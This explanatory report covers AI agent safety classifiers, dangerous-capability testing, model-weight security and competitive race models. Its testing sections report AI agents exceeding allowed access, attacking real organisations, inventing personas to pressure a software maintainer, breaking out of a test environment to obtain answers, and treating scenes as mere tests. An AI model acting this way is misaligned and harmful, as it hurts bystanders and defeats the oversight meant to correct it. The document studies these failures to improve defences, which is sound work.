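In a session with 500 actions, the fast filter alone would block about 42 harmless ones, while the full system would block only about two. But the full system misses about 2.6 times as many real unauthorised actions and about 3.2 times as many artificial data thefts. Its 17 percent miss rate for real unauthorised actions is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

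In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent was trying to help and no attacker was involved, so these misses are failures of alignment more than of security.

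A wrongly blocked action does little harm here, because the agent learns the reason and can try another way. It stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Under the threshold rule for filters, this lower harm from false positives justifies stricter blocking.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and injected text can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also lacks context. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

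In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Using both would have raised the share to only 89.6 percent, so on these figures the human check added almost nothing except delay. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Auto mode therefore seems to improve both security and speed for users who had been approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

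Auto mode's protection against prompt injection is harder to judge. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded when those models ran with no checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The effect of an automatic reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate fell from 19.0 percent with full access to 5.8 percent with OpenAI's own reviewer switched on. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model and not on either reviewer. A determined attacker would tune them on the reviewer too.

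Auto mode has done worse in outside testing. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to change computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions. Many of those actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier to save time. Ordinary work involves far fewer such requests, so the 81 percent figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, but the test does show that leaving those edits unchecked is a weakness.

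### Isolation and realism in testing

People who test agents for dangerous abilities have reasons to loosen the restrictions that a product needs. They want to know the most an attacker could do with a model, and an agent without network access or tools may look weaker than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore used to allow internet access in its tests of hacking ability and have the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off.

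In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks it had built. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in ten of the runs an agent stopped attacking the simulated targets for a time and acted against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions in all. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

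The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. The testers had not expected an agent to use the connection to approach strangers, and they had not told the agents to avoid outsiders because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, but an agent also misbehaved in some of the correctly configured runs. The actions began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July.

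The open connection also made the experiment's results less reliable. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so "nine in 43" is a poor estimate of how often an agent working alone would behave this way.

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence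 of misalignment even when the model reasons that the scene is a simulation. If they are right, a closed test can reveal more about alignment than its artificial setting suggests, and testers need the open internet less for that purpose.

Testers who remove an agent's tools when measuring its hacking ability will underestimate the attacker. Finer permissions can limit the agent while keeping much of the test's realism. For example, an agent that needs to download a program does not need to open accounts or write to strangers. AISI must now justify internet access for each test, and it limits what agents can reach and monitors runs as they happen. The changes took time. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident, and about two months later, on 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work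 could resume.

An agent's test environment also has to be isolated in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search had overlooked a set of runs that were also online.

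## Protecting model weights without stopping research

Filters, vetting and permissions protect a model only while its developer controls the computers it runs on. A thief who copies the weights escapes all three and, like any user of an open-weight model, can train away its refusals. The thief also saves the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens for a model of that kind. The thief also needs the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

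Locking a model's weights away completely would stop research. Training changes the weights at every step, and fine-tuning, testing and answering customers all use them. Long training runs also regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that work can resume after a crash. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank FAI, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

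Most research with a model's weights doesn't require anyone to have a copy of the file, so engineers can reduce the conflict between security and research. Some developers had not taken advantage of this by 2025, when a speaker in the talk *Security* said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker each should stop:

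| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
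| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A developer can't make up for a gap in one defence by spending more on another, because a thief needs only one route. Even excellent encryption on the main servers won't protect the weights if an engineer has left an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

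RAND's experts largely agreed on security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also gave very different estimates of how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity.

### What the highest level would take

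In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that proven technology was enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. Such facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would make them nearly unusable for a research team that rewrites its software every day.

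The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants to cover training and research as well. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants SL5 to be available to developers by 2028 or 2029, and wants them to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

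In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars and says they are unlikely to be built without US government support. Delay is also expensive. According to a Carnegie Endowment financial model (2026), opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. If the cost is proportional to the delay, each month of construction delay caused by security work would cost about $42 million. That figure covers the data centre's finances but not the research its users could not do in the meantime.

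### Fewer people and two-person approval

Everyone who can copy the weights is someone a spy can bribe, blackmail or impersonate. Suppose that 50 employees can each copy them alone, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of being under an attacker's control. The chance that at least one of them is under such control is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

If each employee who can copy the weights has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 39 percent with 50 employees and 18 percent with 20. The 30 who lose access must then ask a colleague for help or work through restricted software, which slows an engineer trying to find out why a training run failed. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software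 reduces the disagreement, because a researcher who can run tests on a model but has no command for copying it is much less dangerous.

With two-person approval, an attacker must control two employees instead of one. In the same example, the chance that an attacker controls at least two of the 20 is only 1.7 percent, though it would be higher if a spy agency that had recruited one employee went looking for a second. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two approvers of an operation on the weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers.

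Requiring a second person's approval mainly slows unplanned work. If a training run crashes at night and an engineer wants to move a checkpoint to other machines, the move has to wait until someone else approves it. Asking for approval too often would also cause the same approval fatigue that Anthropic found among users of its programming agent, so the requirement suits rare operations better than routine ones.

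### Limits on outgoing data

A hardware limit on outgoing data can prevent theft even when an attacker has taken over the software and nobody has noticed. The time needed to send a file is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / bandwidth in bits per second

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second it leaves in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice. The same limit applies to legitimate transfers:

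| Transfer | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 written answers of 2,000 tokens | 8 megabytes | Under 0.01 seconds | About 1 minute |
| One layer's internal activity over a million tokens | 20 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 44 hours |
| A fine-tuned copy of the model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |

The table assumes 4 bytes per token of text, and 10,000 2-byte numbers for one layer's activity on one token. A researcher who only reads answers would barely notice the lower limit. Someone studying the model's internals would wait nearly two days for the data, or would have to run the analysis where the weights are stored and send out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues recommend the second approach, and also suggest removing a reasoning model's long chain of thought from its answers before sending them out.

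Training one model at several sites is harder to reconcile with a limit on outbound data. The sites must keep exchanging gradients, and a full set of gradients has as many numbers as the model has weights. If each number takes the same space, a connection that can send one set a day, at about 93 megabits per second, can also send out the whole model in a day. Compressing the gradients would reduce the bandwidth needed, but a thief can compress the weights as well. At 1 megabit per second, storing each weight in a quarter of the space cuts the time needed to steal the model from 93 days to 23. Thiergart and colleagues would require sites to exchange large files on encrypted physical media, and they concede that this may rule out training across several sites.

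Bandwidth limits create a similar problem for a public service. One megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 300 simultaneous answers at 100 tokens per second each. A service that needed 1,000 times as much bandwidth would also give a thief enough to copy out the model's weights in a little over two hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would hardly affect legitimate use, while others expected them to harm it severely, and either view can be right depending on the work.

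### Isolated hardware

Under the draft SL5 standard, models that need the highest protection stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. The chips decrypt the weights internally, so an attacker who controls the rest of the computer still can't read them. This stops most remote attacks and many physical ones.

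The standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who wants to change one line of an experiment and rerun it must first get the new version tested and signed. If that takes two hours, a researcher who used to make twenty quick changes a day, one after another, can now make about four. Thiergart and colleagues limit the slowdown by letting researchers try out code quickly elsewhere on the isolated network, without direct access to the protected weights. New training data also arrives more slowly, because it is held in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks and a person has reviewed anything suspicious.

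Isolation also depends on chips that developers can't yet buy. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and new security features take chipmakers years to develop.

### Vetting staff and suppliers

The standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Staff at the top two levels and their references go through verified interviews, and staff at the top level also work under intensive monitoring. These measures are meant to catch spies who apply for jobs and employees who are being bribed or threatened. Vetting slows hiring and makes collaboration awkward. In the most secure areas, a visiting academic would need a fully vetted escort at all times and could not bring a wireless device. Companies also lack a government's powers to investigate applicants, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether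 private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

Developers need to check their suppliers because an attacker can tamper with a chip before it is delivered. The standard calls for approved manufacturers, continuous assessment of suppliers, and inspection of critical parts, for instance by X-ray. These checks delay the use of new hardware, which can make researchers wait longer to start large training runs.

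### Where developers stand

According to *Security*, developers' security levels were not public in 2025. Their safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities to required safeguards, offered some evidence. In the versions Nevo examined, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Those were plans for future models, so actual security may have been better or worse, and both companies may since have changed their plans.

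The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of SL5, and predicts that AI will automate AI research before developers reach it. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights. That would put them below SL5 on RAND's scale, and probably below SL4.

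On 26 October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems, a less protected part of the developer's network, in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

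Anthropic confirmed that the agents had gained limited access to those systems, but said they had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

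If Anthropic's account is right, the weights were safer than the office software. But testers who deliberately limit what they touch reveal little about how well the weights would withstand a thief who wanted them. The Slack messages could matter too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that valuable research methods are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some on. Limits on outgoing data could not prevent that. A competitor who learnt a method this way would still have to pay for its own training run, unlike one who stole the weights.

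### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get what a thief would have stolen. RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value, although the developer may still want to protect unreleased models and check before publication that nobody has tampered with the files. Publishing also removes most of the burden that security places on research, because any university with enough computing power can inspect, alter and test the model without approvals or escorts. But the developer can't withdraw weights it has published, so only the decision to keep a model closed can be reversed later.

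Weight security, like filtering, delays ordinary criminals by only four to seven months, which is how far open models trail closed ones. A state or a rival developer could gain much more from theft, because it could stay at the frontier by stealing each new model instead of paying to train its own.

### How much security to build now

The main argument for starting now is that secure buildings and chips take years to design, so a developer that waits until a model needs SL5 will be too late. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from another think tank, IAPS, adds that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and that some features can't be added later. Companies are building data centres at a record rate, so they are already making many of these choices. Nevo also argues that companies will spend too little if left alone, because the public would bear most of the harm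 from a stolen or sabotaged model.

Nevo also concedes that a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage. If it fell behind as a result, a less careful company would have the most capable model. The sceptics among RAND's experts argue that SL5 would waste money and research time if SL3 were sufficient or if no defence could work against a determined state. Strict isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to examine a model and slows alignment research that needs direct access to the weights.

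Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later when to use them. This seems better for anything that takes years to build, since researchers can keep working as they do today. But the Task Force's target for switching on SL5 is six months, about as long as closed models' lead over open ones. A developer that waited until tests revealed a dangerous ability could be unprotected for most of that lead. To avoid this, it would have to commit to SL5 before training, based on a forecast. Nevo also proposes small prototype facilities that could take in a finished model in an emergency. These would shorten the wait, but they could not support pretraining, so work on the next model would continue under weaker protection.

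## Time for testing and the pressure of competition

Whether a developer should test for more weeks while its rivals keep working depends on what the extra tests are likely to find and how far it would fall behind.

### What testing time buys

Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong, such as deleting a customer's records, in one run out of 1,000. If the runs are independent and testers notice every failure, the chance that they see none in n runs is

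chance of a miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the failure rate. With p = 0.001, testers who do 500 runs miss the failure about 61 percent of the time, and testers who do 3,000 runs miss it about 5 percent of the time. In general, a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/p runs, so a failure that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many. Customers will find what the testers missed. A service with a million runs a day would have this failure about 1,000 times on its first day.

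More computers speed up some of this work. If each run lasts eight hours, 3,000 runs take 1,000 days one after another, but ten days if testers do 100 at a time. However, extra computers can't shorten a single run. If an agent starts to hide its mistakes only after two weeks of continuous work, a test has to last at least two weeks to reveal this. Repairs add more time, because each one changes the model and testers have to repeat the runs.

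Testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. If they spot only half of the failures, the chance of missing the problem in 3,000 runs rises from 5 percent to 22 percent. Reading 3,000 records at ten minutes each would take one person about three months. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but in AISI's hacking tests later agents used accounts and messages that an earlier one had left.

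Some failures appear only in complex settings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. A test that gives one agent one short problem would not reveal this behavior.

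### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of the later reasoning model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation speeds up thousands of standard tests, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which may be the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

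Release dates in 2026 give a rough idea of the pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Frequent releases leave an outside group that wants to examine every model with less time for each. They don't prove that each model had little testing, because a company can test several models at once.

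### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI systems now help build their successors, which may be speeding up AI development. The non-profit evaluator METR studied this effect at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

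That estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on an index of many tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

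The cause of the current acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend over the next year.

The result mattered for Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had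 said in a filing for its share sale that it might do so imminently, and on 10 November it said it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well below and above two, so observed progress alone could hardly have shown whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

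The faster a developer progresses, the more progress a fixed period of testing delays. If a developer now does in six weeks what used to take twelve, a six-week delay holds back twice as much progress as before. Faster progress also gives evaluators more new abilities to examine each month, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Competition also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

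### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the classic account of how competition affects safety. In its model, n teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

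A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, lies between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the weaker team can win only by going below 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which gives it at most a 30 percent chance of a safe victory. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is also 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut safety. But if the leader chose 0.7, the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get almost 0.4, more than the 0.35 it would get by losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent.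 If e were 1, the leader would have to choose 0.3, and the risk would be 70 percent.

The winner's safety level depends on what teams know when they choose. With a maximum of 1 in each case, it is:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level |
| --- | --- |
| No team's capability, not even its own | μ / (n × e) |
| Only its own capability, c | c / (1 + (n − 1) × e) |
| Every team's capability | (best − second best) / e |

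Averaging over the random capabilities, with μ = 1, gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to shrink the gap between the best team and the second best, and a larger gap lets the leader take more precautions. Enmity raises it because losing becomes less acceptable. More surprisingly, knowledge also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, whereas teams that know nothing all have the same chance of winning. But full knowledge can be less dangerous than private knowledge, as in the rows with e = 0.5, because a leader who can see that it is far ahead can take fewer risks.

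The value of μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams with full knowledge and an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the average risk from 67 percent to 23 percent, because the leader is usually too far ahead for the other team to catch up by cutting corners.

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also has only one round, no customers and no regulator. But the model suggests remedies other than slowing down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits, which would make losing less bad. In the first table's last case, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum.

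### When safer technology leads to more risk

The political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors have shown with related models that better safety research can backfire in such a race. If a new technique makes fast development less dangerous, developers may respond by going faster, which can add more risk than the technique removed. Drivers do something similar when they follow other cars more closely because they have better brakes.

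A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two developers each choose to be cautious or fast. If both choose the same, each has a 50 percent chance of winning; if they differ, the fast one has 70 percent. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 percent if it was cautious and 45 percent if it was fast. Each cares only about its own chance of a safe victory. Then somebody invents a technique that cuts both risks to a third:

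| | Rival cautious: be cautious / be fast | Rival fast: be cautious / be fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the technique | **49.5%** / 38.5% | **29.7%** / 27.5% |
| After the technique | 49.8% / **59.5%** | 29.9% / **42.5%** |

The technique changes each developer's best choice from caution to speed, whatever its rival does. As a result, the risk of disaster rises from 1 to 15 percent, and each developer's chance of a safe victory falls from 49.5 to 42.5 percent. An enforceable agreement to stay cautious would let both developers keep the benefit of the technique.

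This outcome depends on whether the technique removes more risk than the extra speed adds. If the technique had cut the fast developers' risk to 1 percent, both would have gone fast with no more danger than before.

### Challenges to the race picture

In some models, making the race safer can leave developers worse off. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which developers who skip safety work save its cost and move s times as fast, but face a disaster with probability r that ruins only them. If the prize for finishing first is far larger than all other payoffs, two developers are jointly better off being safe when r is above 1 − 1/s. However, competition favours skipping safety until r reaches 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, those limits are 33 and 78 percent, and competition does harm only between them. Below 33 percent, skipping safety work is better for both developers, so a rule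 against it would be a mistake. This conclusion depends on the disaster harming no one else, which is hard to assume for the most powerful systems.

Customers can also change the incentives. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who share a market in proportion to their speed, except that one caught neglecting safety gets nothing. Against a safe rival, a developer who skips safety and works 1.5 times as fast takes 60 percent of the market instead of 50. If the chance of being caught is more than one in six, the expected share falls below 50 percent and skipping safety is no longer worthwhile, unless safety work is expensive. Inspectors inside companies would raise the chance of being caught.

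In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Company boards may behave differently, but the result suggests that a developer that slows down should watch the rivals behind it as well as those ahead.

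*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites newer work by Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace, whereas they made the race safer in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete repeatedly. In a single race, a team that discovers it is behind can only respond by taking more risk. When firms compete repeatedly and can see each other's capabilities, each can check whether the other is keeping its side of a bargain and stop cooperating if it isn't.

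*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also gives three reasons developers race. They prefer benefits now to benefits later, they would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and they may lose the prize if they slow down. An agreement among all developers would address only the last reason. Because of the other two, even a developer with no rivals might move too fast for everyone else's good.

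Other critics argue that the winner would gain nothing worth having. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. This supports a lower e in the 2016 model, because a government that expects an uncontrolled system to be a disaster whoever builds it has less reason to fear a careful rival's victory.

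### Anthropic's delay and two waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress across the industry in September 2026, citing the acceleration and the Hugging Face breach. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies supported the general direction, and that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. There were still no new laws by early December.

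In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then set out draft principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. The company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some but far from all of the lost time.

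Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models to work on alignment and security, and more than 100 others were now following them. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. Models already on sale remained available.

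The essay contains two waiting periods that are easy to confuse. Both would stop a developer from using a powerful new model straight away to build the next one:

| | Anthropic's own wait | Proposed legal wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Who must wait | Anthropic | All companies at or near the frontier |
| Which models | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
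| Status | Voluntary experiment | Suggestion to lawmakers |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during its own 14 days.

A wait delays a developer by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast, 14 days with the old model achieve as much as about 11 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets the developer back about 3 days, and a 90-day wait about 21. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. The wait therefore slows developers most when each model greatly accelerates work on the next, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

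### Is the delay too small, or even real?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. If the sixth generation from now were one that humans could not control, these waits would delay it by 84 days. The proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures assume that research pauses during each wait, so the actual delays would be shorter. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

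Amodei replies that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that if Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of a good outcome and its rivals have only 60 percent, leaving the field to them would be a mistake.

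That bet depends on what the rivals would do next. Let q be the chance that Anthropic's stopping would lead everyone else to stop as well, and count a general stop as a good outcome. Stopping is then better if

q + (1 − q) × 0.6 > 0.8

which means that q must be more than one half. Häggström's moral principle doesn't depend on q, but anyone who argues from consequences needs an estimate of it, as well as of the two success rates. A company has an obvious temptation to rate itself above its competitors.

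Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race towards safety standards he regards as woefully inadequate.

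Others doubt that the delay set Anthropic back much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from an announcement, though evaluators with employee-like access could. Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that an earlier call to slow down, in June, came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November announcement. But moving more than 100 technical staff away from building new models is a real sacrifice, whatever the motive.

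### Who would bear the cost of slowing down?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can absorb fixed audit costs that small ones can't. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 percent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 20 percent if it is $100 million.

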